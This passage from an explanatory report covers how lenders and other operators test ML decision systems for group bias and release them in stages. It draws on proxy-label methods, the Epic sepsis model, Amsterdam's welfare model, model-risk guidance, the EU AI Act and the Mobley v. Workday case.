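Labelling errors that correlate with approval can enlarge the measured gap instead. Suppose the labels depend heavily on addresses. The 400 members of A mislabelled as B live in poor neighbourhoods, and the lender approves 160 of them. The 400 members of B mislabelled as A live in richer neighbourhoods, and the lender approves 320 of them. The measured approval rates are then 78% for A and 42.4% for B, a gap of 35.6 points.

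A lender that knows only its error rates cannot determine the true gap between groups A and B. With 400 errors in each direction, a measured gap of 19.2 points could come from a true gap anywhere from 44.2 points in A's favour to 5.8 points in B's. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows more generally that proxies alone usually cannot identify a disparity.

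American regulators relied on BISG in a case that led to a $98 million fine against a car-loan company, and later studies found that the method seemed to exaggerate gaps. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains why. In its simplest example, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood that is 70% group A and nobody in an equally large poor neighbourhood that is 70% group B. The true gap in approval rates is 40 points, but labelling everyone by their neighbourhood's majority produces a gap of 100. In another example, the lender slightly favours group B within each neighbourhood, and a true gap of 10 points is measured as 46.

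This method, called thresholding, gives each person the label whose probability passes a set threshold and drops anyone with no such label from the analysis. Weighting instead counts an applicant with a 75% chance of being in B as three-quarters of a member of B and a quarter of a member of A. It gives the correct 40 points in the first example. Chen and colleagues also tried both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications that included the applicant's race, using only neighbourhood as the proxy because the public data contain no surnames. Weighting understated the gaps, while thresholding overstated them and, at a threshold of 90%, left 63% of applicants without a label.

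The error in group B's weighted approval rate is

−E[Cov(B, Y | Z)] ÷ P(B)

where B is 1 for members of the group, Y is 1 for approval and Z is the name and address. If the lender approves fewer members of B than of A among people with the same name and address, the covariance is negative. Group B's rate then comes out too high and the gap too small. The error disappears if Z includes everything the decision depends on, but a credit model uses debts and past repayments, which census tables do not cover.

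McCartan and colleagues developed a correction called BIRDiE, which exploits differences between surnames in the same neighbourhood. Suppose people with one surname are 80% A and the lender approves 70% of them, while an equal number with another surname are 20% A and it approves 55%. If approval depends on the group and not on the name itself, the two groups' approval rates a and b must satisfy

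0.8a + 0.2b = 70 and 0.2a + 0.8b = 55

The solution is a = 75 and b = 50, a gap of 25 points. Weighting the same data gives 67 and 58, a gap of 9 points. Real data contain many more surnames than groups, so BIRDiE estimates the rates that best fit all the surnames.

In a test on North Carolina's voter file, the true gap between Black and White voters in registration as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points. The most common existing method estimated it at 24.1 points and BIRDiE at 48.5. BIRDiE is less reliable where staff treat people differently because of their names, which is one of the things a fair-lending test should detect. It is therefore better suited to testing an automated model that never receives names than a loan officer who reads them. In either case, the lender should check the labels against a survey sample, which can show whether errors in the labels are related to approval.

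### The EU's Article 4a and US credit law

EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. The AI Act originally made an exception for bias testing by providers of high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a new Article 4a, in force since July 27, 2026, which extends the exception to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. For example, a lender that bought its credit model can now use the exception to test the model for ethnic bias.

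The processing must be strictly necessary, and the operator must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. The operator must limit re-use of the data, protect them with up-to-date measures such as replacing names with codes, and control and document who has access. It may not pass the data to other parties. It must record why it needed the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

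The European Commission proposed a looser test of "necessity", according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The EU's data protection authorities objected in January 2026. They wanted the processing to remain strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, the National Law Review reports. The Council and Parliament restored strict necessity, but the scope is still broad. It covers any AI system whose biases are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

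The safeguards also make testing harder. The ban on passing data to others complicates the use of an outside auditor, and a lender that deletes the data after correcting a gap cannot check later whether the gap has returned. The extension does not require operators to test, so an operator that would rather not know about a gap can choose not to collect the data.

US credit law restricts collection more tightly and now gives lenders less reason to measure gaps. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* describes an April 2026 rule that removed the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful for its unjustified effects on a group, even without intent to discriminate. The rule took effect on July 21, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Two organisations sued to overturn it on October 29, according to an announcement from the legal centre that helps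 represent them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Theirs is the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. States can still set their own rules. New Jersey has a new rule on discriminatory effects, which mortgage lenders are challenging in federal court (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

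### Small and intersecting groups

Even complete data leave some groups too small to measure well, especially when the lender combines attributes. Six racial categories, two sexes and four age bands make 48 subgroups. Looking at each attribute separately avoids this problem but can miss real gaps. Suppose the lender approves 90% of creditworthy men in group A and creditworthy women in group B, but only 70% of creditworthy women in A and creditworthy men in B. If the four subgroups are equal in size, the approval rate is 80% for men, women, group A and group B, so comparing by sex or by group alone shows no gap.

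Suppose that 60 of the 1,200 creditworthy applicants in group B are women over 60, and the lender approves 42 of them, or 70%. The margin of error is about 12 points either way. The lender could merge them with the rest of group B, whose overall rate is 82%, but this would hide them, because raising their rate from 70% to 82% would change group B's figure by only 0.6 points.

Pooling results over time keeps the subgroup separate. Pooling four quarters with 60 such applicants each would halve the margin of error but hide recent changes. If the lender approved 80% of them for three quarters and 40% in the fourth, the yearly figure would be 70%.

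Statisticians often prefer shrinkage, also called partial pooling, which moves an unreliable rate towards the average of a larger group. A simple version is

adjusted rate = (n × own rate + k × larger group's rate) ÷ (n + k)

where n is the size of the subgroup and k sets how strongly the larger group counts. Analysts usually estimate k from how much rates vary between subgroups. With k = 60, the older women's 70% becomes 76%. McCartan and colleagues recommend a more elaborate form of partial pooling for places where some racial groups have few members. Treating every place separately leaves too little data in each, while assuming the same rates everywhere makes local estimates useless.

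Shrinkage reduces false alarms, but it also moves the estimated rates of the smallest groups furthest toward the overall rate. A subgroup of 15 people with a true approval rate of 50% would typically be estimated at about 76%. The lender should therefore report the raw counts alongside the adjusted rates. For a group this small, it can also have someone read every refusal.

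## Testing where the system will be used and releasing it in stages

A lender that buys a credit model usually gets test results from the supplier, often broken down by group. Those results come from other lenders' customers, and the lender's own applicants may differ in ways that change how well the model works. The best-documented example of this problem is a hospital model from Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of electronic health records.

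### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model scores a random person who has the outcome higher than a random person who does not. A perfect model gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. Suppose a credit model gives scores of 90, 70 and 60 to three people who would repay, and 80 and 50 to two who would default. The model correctly ranks four of the six pairs of a repayer and a defaulter, so its AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67.

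In 2021 a University of Michigan team led by Andrew Wong tested the Epic model on 38,455 admissions and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the findings. The two sides disagreed partly over what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts Epic's analysis given its definition of sepsis, but objects that the definition relies on billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be useful to patients.

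The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards comes too late to be a warning. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began.

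Later tests mostly agreed with the Michigan team's findings. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined results from 11 sites and got 0.65. In one included study, the figure ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals, so even a good average would have been little guide to performance at an individual hospital.

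Epic released a much better second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, close to Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The new version beat the old one at every site. But false alarms are still common, and staff have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that develops within 12 hours. Epic told the researchers that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

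### The stages of a release

The lender can find problems like these by testing in stages, exposing more applicants to a new model only as the evidence improves. Suppose it has added rent records to its model, and the new version has met the release conditions in the supplier's tests. The lender receives 4,000 applications a month, 800 of them from group B. The limits below are invented.

| Stage | What the lender measures in each group | Moves on if | Goes back if |
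|---|---|---|---|
| Local validation | error rates on the lender's own past applications | it meets every release condition | it fails one |
| Stress tests | decisions after the lender damages or shifts the inputs | the system catches every planted fault, and the lender has a plan for each shift | a fault changes decisions without a warning |
| Silent running for three months | approvals, missing data and cases referred to staff | approval rates are within 5 points of those in validation | a larger difference has no good explanation |
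| 5% of applications | wrong records, complaints and overturned decisions | 600 decisions show no serious fault | one serious fault appears |
| 25% of applications, then all | approval rates, appeals and early missed payments | gaps are within their limits after 400 applicants from group B | a gap exceeds its limit |

A model that goes back should normally start again at local validation, because fixing one fault can cause another.

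### Local validation

For local validation, the lender takes its own recent applications, leaves out any that it or the supplier used for training, and runs the rest through the exact version of the system it plans to use. It then calculates the measures in its release conditions separately for each group.

The lender should also set its own cut-off, using different applications from those in the final test. Wong and colleagues found that the score at which the new Epic model would catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

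The outcome also has to match the lender's own definition. Dutta and colleagues tested the second Epic model on the same patients against three standard definitions of sepsis, and its AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on the definition. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) examines how the method of counting also affects the result. At Michigan, the second model's AUROC was 0.82 when Wong and colleagues judged it once per hospital visit, and 0.75 when they judged every score by whether sepsis followed within four hours.

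AUROC is also a poor fairness measure by itself, because each group's figure only reflects how well the model ranks people within that group. Dutta and colleagues report 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for White patients under the definition the model was trained on, but the higher figure does not show that the model is fair to Black patients. If a credit model scored everyone in group B ten points too low, their order and the group's AUROC would stay the same, but fewer of them would reach the cut-off. The lender therefore needs to know the true positive rate in each group at the cut-off it will use.

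If the model fails, retraining it on local data may help. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) tested models that predict which patients will return to hospital, using data from Maryland and Florida. A model from the US Medicare agency did poorly as supplied, but retraining it on local data improved its predictions and reduced bias between groups. Hospitals still differed widely, so a result for a whole state may not hold for one hospital.

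### Stress tests

Validation uses records in which the inputs were mostly as expected. In a stress test, the lender deliberately corrupts the inputs. It might empty the field for missed payments, enter monthly incomes as annual ones or mix up two applicants' credit files, and then run the same applications again.

Suppose the lender tests its system by emptying the missed-payments field, as the credit bureau's format change did in the earlier example. If the approval rate rises from 71% to 83% and the system gives no warning, it fails the test. The lender can change its code to treat an empty field as unknown and send the application to a loan officer. It should then check how often the field is empty in each group. If people in group B are less likely to have borrowed before, their field will be empty more often, and more of them will have to wait for a loan officer.

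Other stress tests change the mix of applicants. In the lender's original test, 80% of group A would repay, and 5.3% of the group's approved borrowers would default, within the 6% limit. Suppose a recession cuts the share who would repay to 70%, while the true and false positive rates stay at 90% and 20%. Out of every 100 applicants from the group, the lender would approve 63 who repay and 6 who default, so 8.7% of approved borrowers would default. The default rate would exceed the limit even though the model would be no worse at telling good payers from bad ones. The lender can decide in advance whether to raise the cut-off or stop using the model if this happens.

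### Leaving uncertain cases to staff

A system can also abstain, leaving a case to a person when the score is close to the cut-off or the inputs look unlike the training data. Abstaining usually lowers the error rate on the cases the system decides, but it may help one group more than another.

In the original test, the model was wrong about 12% of applicants in both groups. Suppose the lender refers 800 applicants in group A to staff, including 480 that the model would have got wrong, and 500 in group B, including 80 it would have got wrong. The model's error rate on the remaining applicants falls to 480/7,200, or 6.7%, in group A, but only to 160/1,500, or 10.7%, in group B. Referring applicants to staff has created a gap in the model's error rates, because its mistakes in group B were further from the cut-off. A larger share of group B also has to wait for a decision. The lender should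 therefore set limits on both the referral rate and the remaining error rate in each group.

Abstention can also make published results look better. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the new model's scores in a patient's first hour if a blood count is not yet available. Wong and colleagues followed this advice and left out patients who developed sepsis before the model could give a usable score. These were 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Counting them as misses would lower the share of cases caught at Michigan from 60% to about 42%. Doctors may have recognised many of these cases without help, but a hospital that expects the model to cover every patient needs to know about them.

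### Silent running

In silent running, the system scores real cases as they arrive, but nobody acts on the scores. Dutta and colleagues did this with the second Epic model at Mass General Brigham, a group of Massachusetts hospitals. From March to August 2024, the model scored adult patients every 15 minutes and stored the results where clinicians could not see them. The study covered 198,494 visits.

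At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 21% of all visits. About one in nine flagged patients had sepsis. Its AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital with results like these could reasonably release the model in its emergency department and hold it back from intensive care.

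Hiding the scores also keeps the model from affecting the results of its own test. Wong and colleagues studied the model while it was sending alerts to staff. An alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and these orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so the alerts could make some of the model's predictions look right. The researchers found no significant rise in recorded sepsis after the switch to the new model, which makes a large effect less likely.

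Running a model silently, without showing staff its alerts, cannot show whether staff would respond well or patients would benefit. Dutta and colleagues mention a study that found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts from the first Epic model. The study compared patients before and after the change, and Dutta and colleagues warn that the odds may have fallen only because staff started recording milder cases.

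Lenders see repayment only for people they approve, so silent running cannot test the model on applicants whom the old process refuses. Statisticians call this problem "selective labels". A lender can learn more by approving a few randomly chosen applicants just below the cut-off. If it approves 40 people with a 75% chance of repaying, it can expect about 30 to repay and 10 to default. Using the earlier costs of four units for a default and one for a missed good loan, the defaults would cost about 40 units and the repaid loans would save about 30, so the experiment would cost the lender about 10 units.

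### Releasing to a small share of cases

The lender should choose the first live cases at random. If it tries the model at only one branch, any difference in results may come from that branch's customers or staff. If the model decides 5% of applications, that is 200 cases a month, 40 of them from group B. After three months, group B's approval rate would still have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. This stage can therefore reveal obvious faults, such as decisions based on the wrong person's file, but not a moderate gap between groups.

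Reaching 400 applicants from group B, which gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, would take ten months with a 5% share but only two with a 25% share. This is a good reason to increase the share once the obvious faults are gone. Defaults take even longer to appear because the lender defines them over two years of payments, so the lender has to rely on early missed payments at first and continue measuring after full release.

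A pilot in Utah uses a similar approach for medical prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes an AI from Nolla Health that can prescribe acne treatments from a short list of creams and other topical products. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample.

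If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. After 500 prescriptions without an error, the upper limit is about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physician catches every error, and they apply only to patients as a whole. If 10 of the first 100 patients had dark skin, on which redness is harder to see, the error rate for them could still be as high as 26% even if the physician found no errors. A required number of patients is easy to enforce, but it works better as a release condition when combined with a maximum error rate and a minimum number of patients from each group.

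In 2026 Anthropic used stages for a different reason, to give defenders time to fix weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. In April it limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software, as Epoch AI describes in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The first stage was less useful for predicting how the public would use the model, because Anthropic had chosen the first users for their security work.

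### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tested a welfare model on live cases and then abandoned it, as Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) report in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. Caseworkers in the city decide which welfare applications look suspicious enough to investigate. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations of applicants find nothing wrong. The city hoped that with the model, called Smart Check, it could investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases.

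The city took more care than most. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, and the developers tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect, and consulted outside experts and a council that represents welfare recipients, which opposed the project. When they tested for bias, they found that the first version, trained on about 3,400 past investigations, wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others. They then changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases, which greatly reduced the gap in their tests.

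In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. Smart Check also sent more people for investigation than the caseworkers did, but was no better at finding errors. The city ended the project that November, and caseworkers continued to choose whom to investigate. Lighthouse Reports later found that the model was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, which the city had not measured.

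The reversal probably has more than one cause. The training data covered only people the city had already chosen to investigate, so a correction that worked on them might not work on all new applicants. The pilot also had fairly few people in each group, so the exact size of each gap is uncertain.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city, thought nobody could fix the problems with using such a model on real people. To critics like him, the failure after so much care suggests that cities should not score welfare applicants for suspicion at all. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, had seen a chance to make the process more efficient and less biased. Defenders can point out that caseworkers may be biased too, and that abandoning the model does not reduce their bias.

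Smart Check had passed the city's bias tests on old data, but the pilot revealed new gaps before the city used the model on every applicant. This is good evidence for testing on live cases, though it doesn't settle whether governments should use such models.

### How many hospitals test their models

The best figures on how common local testing is come from American hospitals. The American Hospital Association's survey asks hospitals what share of their predictive models have been evaluated on data from their own hospital or health system. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for hospitals that use such models.

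| Type of check | Most or all models, 2023 | Most or all models, 2024 | At least a few models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 74% |
| Monitoring after release | not asked | 58% | 79% |

Other studies of the same survey give slightly different figures. Those in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) are within about a point of the "most or all" figures. An earlier analysis of the 2023 data found 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports the lowest figures for 2024, with 66% for accuracy and 53% for both bias and monitoring. It includes hospitals whose models are not connected to their electronic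 health records, and these hospitals probably test less. Counting hospitals that check only a few of their models, instead of those that check most, changes the figures more than the choice of study does.

Independent hospitals do the least testing and monitoring of their models. In 2024, 41% of them checked most or all of their models for accuracy, 31% checked for bias and 38% monitored them after release, compared with 76%, 62% and 62% of hospitals in larger systems. Government-owned and small rural hospitals were also below average. Local testing was more common at hospitals with higher profit margins and at those that built their own models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

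The true rates may well be lower, because hospitals report their own practices and only about half responded in 2024. The survey also doesn't cover how good the tests were or whether a bad result ever stopped a release. In 2024, 21% of hospitals using predictive models answered "don't know" when asked about bias checks.

Adoption is moving faster. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the rate a year earlier. Everson and colleagues looked at hospitals that were using generative AI in 2024 or planned to within a year. Those that did all three checks on most of their predictive models were 12 percentage points less likely to be using generative AI already than those that did only one.

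A small hospital may have too few patients for a useful test, or nobody to run it. Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, suggest that similar hospitals combine their test data, or use a model only for common conditions where the evidence is good. They also want suppliers to provide ready-made tools for local testing, and question whether a hospital that cannot test a system safely should use it. A small lender could ask its supplier for similar tools, and make the purchase depend on the test results.

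## Assigning responsibility among suppliers, operators and users

A fault that a test reveals will remain unless somebody has the job of fixing it, and with ML systems it is often unclear who that is. In the earlier example of the empty missed-payments field, the credit bureau had announced its new file format in an email that nobody at the lender read. An engineer had written the code that treats an empty field as no missed payments. The supplier's analysts had trained a model that gives the field a lot of weight, a manager had approved the release, and a loan officer who saw only a good score signed a loan that the borrower couldn't repay. Several of these people could have prevented the loan, and each can truthfully say that the others contributed to it.

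Political scientists call this the problem of many hands. Blame often falls on whoever was nearest to the failure, a person the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the human operator of an automated system may similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and its maker. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. Many accounts focused on the pilots' errors, although long reliance on automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

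The loan officer could easily end up in the same position, having signed a bad loan. If the lender disciplines the officer but doesn't change the code, the same mistake will happen with the next application.

### Roles inside the lender

To avoid this, the lender has to name the responsible people before anything goes wrong. It first lists every system that makes or informs decisions about people, including features that came with other software. A model that chooses who receives loan offers by post belongs on the list, because people who never get an offer may never apply. The lender then fills the following roles for each system.

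| Role | Person at the lender | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | head of consumer lending | pay for repairs, and answer for the system's results |
| Builder | lead engineer | change the code, but not release it |
| Validator | risk analyst who did not work on the system | see all the data, repeat any test and report faults |
| Release authority | head of credit risk | refuse or restrict a release, or sign an exception |
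| Stop authority | duty manager | switch to manual decisions at any hour |
| User | loan officer | overrule a score and give a reason |

The system's owner needs a budget for repairs, because without one they would take the blame for failures they could not fix. The validator should not report to the owner or the builder, because both may want a quick launch.

Stopping the system should be easier than restarting it. A duty manager who sees the approval rate jump on a Saturday should be able to stop the system without first finding an executive, but the restart can wait for the head of credit risk. The lender also needs enough loan officers to decide applications by hand while the system is stopped. If each officer can decide 400 a month, the lender needs ten to handle its 4,000 monthly applications. With only four, the queue would grow by 2,400 applications a month, and the duty manager would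 hesitate to stop the system.

### Linking each decision to a version and a person

The lender also needs a record of each decision. For the bad loan, it might look like this.

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Application | no. 48213, March 3, 10:42 |
| Versions | model 2.1, input code 5.7, cut-off 80% |
| Missed payments, as received | empty |
| Missed payments, as used | 0 |
| Output | 84% chance of repaying, approve |
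| Person | loan officer 17, no change, no warning on screen |

The record shows that the bureau sent nothing, that the lender's own code supplied the zero, and that the loan officer had no sign of a problem. If the lender had stored only the model's inputs, it couldn't tell this applicant from one who really had no missed payments.

With such records, the lender can find everyone else the fault affected. If the fault lasted ten days, the system processed about 1,300 applications in that time. In the earlier stress test, an empty field raised the approval rate from 71% to 83%, so about 160 people would have got loans the lender would normally have refused. The lender can identify them by rerunning the applications with the correct data.

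A log of the model's inputs and outputs does not record who chose the cut-off or why. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want organisations to record human decisions too, at every stage from commissioning a system to investigating complaints about it. They also warn that too much information, or the wrong kind, can make a process harder to understand. For example, a year of server logs would do little to help a regulator understand one refusal.

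### US guidance for banks

American bank regulators have asked for roles like these since 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance known as SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, set out in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

Under SR 26-2, a bank rates each model's importance by its purpose and how much business depends on it. A consumer loan model would rate highly. For a model that forecasts help desk calls, the bank might only need to list it, monitor its performance and check whether its use has grown. The bank also considers how models could fail together. If the lender's credit and fraud models both use the bureau's file, the empty field could damage both at the same time.

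The agencies call independent checking "effective challenge". The people who do it need the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get changes made. Without that standing, an analyst could find and report the 8-point gap in the lender's true positive rates, and the launch could still go ahead. Banks generally validate a model before they first use it. If an urgent need prevents this, the agencies suggest explaining the model's limitations to the people concerned and restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Internal auditors check that these arrangements work, but generally do not repeat the validators' tests.

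SR 26-2 is looser than its predecessor, SR 11-7. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, describes SR 11-7 as a system of named accountability, in which each model had an owner, an independent validator, performance thresholds and monitoring duties. The agencies still recommend clear roles, but now say that good validation depends more on rigour than on how a bank organises its departments. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, whereas the frequency now depends on the model. Regulators will not criticise a bank solely for departing from SR 26-2, but they can still act against legal violations and unsafe practices.

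The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank with $5 billion would normally follow its own procedures, unless it relied heavily on complex models or did business unusual for a small bank.

SR 26-2 also leaves out generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps with little supervision. The agencies consider both too new and fast-changing to include. The guidance would therefore cover the lender's credit model but not its chat assistant, for which the lender would have to choose its own controls. The *American Banker* article acknowledges that SR 11-7 suited language models badly, but argues against removing it without a replacement, because examiners will still ask banks how they test and monitor these systems. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use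 of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

The more serious omission for fairness is that the definition of model risk covers only adverse financial consequences. A wrong refusal usually harms the applicant more than the bank, so a bank could follow all of this guidance without comparing error rates between groups. Fair-lending law still applies separately, but the OCC also used the April bulletin to withdraw its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit-scoring models, including an appendix on compliance.

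### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between organisations. It treats most credit scoring and many uses in hiring as high-risk.

| Matter | Provider (the supplier) | Deployer (the operator) |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | test and document the system, and complete the required assessment | follow the provider's instructions for use |
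| Data | check the quality of the training data | manage the input data it controls |
| Oversight | design the system so that people can oversee it | assign competent people to do so |
| Logs | build in automatic logging | keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Faults | correct the system and report serious incidents | tell the provider and the authorities |
| People affected | give deployers the information they need | inform people about whom the system helps decide |

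Article 26 of the Act sets out the deployer's duties, which the European Commission summarises in *Article 26*. The people overseeing the system must have the necessary "competence, training and authority", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. This offers some protection against moral crumple zones, since a loan officer who isn't allowed to overrule a score would not qualify. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, an organisation chart is poor evidence that a deployer has met this duty. Better evidence would be the reviewer's name and powers, the events that should make them step in, whom they then contact, and a record of what happened.

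Six months is a short time to keep logs in lending. The lender defines a default over two years of payments, so if it deleted its logs after six months, it would not yet know which decisions were wrong.

These duties do not bind the lender yet. The July 2026 amendment moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit and employment, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reports. The rules for high-risk systems inside products such as medical devices start on August 2, 2028, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. If the lender signs a three-year contract for a credit model in January 2027, the new rules will apply for about two of the three years, so the contract should cover these duties.

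Under Article 25, an operator becomes a provider, whether or not it intends to, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market or substantially modifies one. Retraining a bought model on local data often improves it, but could count as a substantial modification if the provider's original assessment did not allow for the retraining.

### What the operator needs from the contract

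An operator that buys a model often cannot see its code or training data, because suppliers treat them as trade secrets. The American agencies acknowledge this in SR 26-2 but still recommend that banks validate bought models and check their results. The AI Act provides for free template contract terms, which appear in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. These terms are voluntary and concern contracts between a provider and the companies that supply its components, so a lender that buys a model has to negotiate its own.

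The law firm Fisher Phillips advises employers to ask for documents on bias testing and for contractual assurances about non-discrimination and data transparency. The lender could turn this into more specific requirements:

- error rates for each group at the cut-off it will use, with the number of people behind each figure
- notice before any change to the model, and a version number with every score
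- access to its own applicants' data and scores, even after the contract ends
- help with complaints and regulators' questions by a fixed deadline
- compensation if a fault in the model causes harm.

Compensation may be the hardest of these to get. The *American Banker* article puts the usual cap on a supplier's liability at 12 months of fees. If the lender pays $200,000 a year and a fault in the model costs the lender $3 million in compensation to applicants, it could recover only $200,000 from the supplier.

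The lender can check for unannounced changes without seeing inside the model. It can submit the same 200 old applications every week, and if the scores change, the supplier has probably altered the model.

### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit is testing whether a supplier is directly liable when its software discriminates. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. Employers use Workday's software to collect and screen job applications. Mobley alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through it since 2017 without getting one. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later, which suggests nobody had read it.

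The federal laws in the case cover employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that as a software vendor it was neither. In January 2024 the court dismissed Mobley's first complaint because he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency, according to the law firm Proskauer. He then also argued that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, filed a brief supporting direct liability for vendors, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

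In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the theory that Workday could be liable as an agent of employers to proceed in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Lin noted that the anti-discrimination laws define "employer" to include any agent of an employer. If employers delegate a traditional function such as rejecting candidates, the company that takes it on can be liable for how it does so. Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges without its customers' knowledge. The lawyer conceded that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer could succeed only if the employer knew. Lin concluded that, without liability for agents, it seemed nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination.

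Lin again rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, and found that the complaint did not adequately allege that the company intended to discriminate. The surviving claims concern disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. Workday would not be liable as an agent if its software merely applied an employer's own criteria, as a spreadsheet does when an employer uses it to sort applicants by age.

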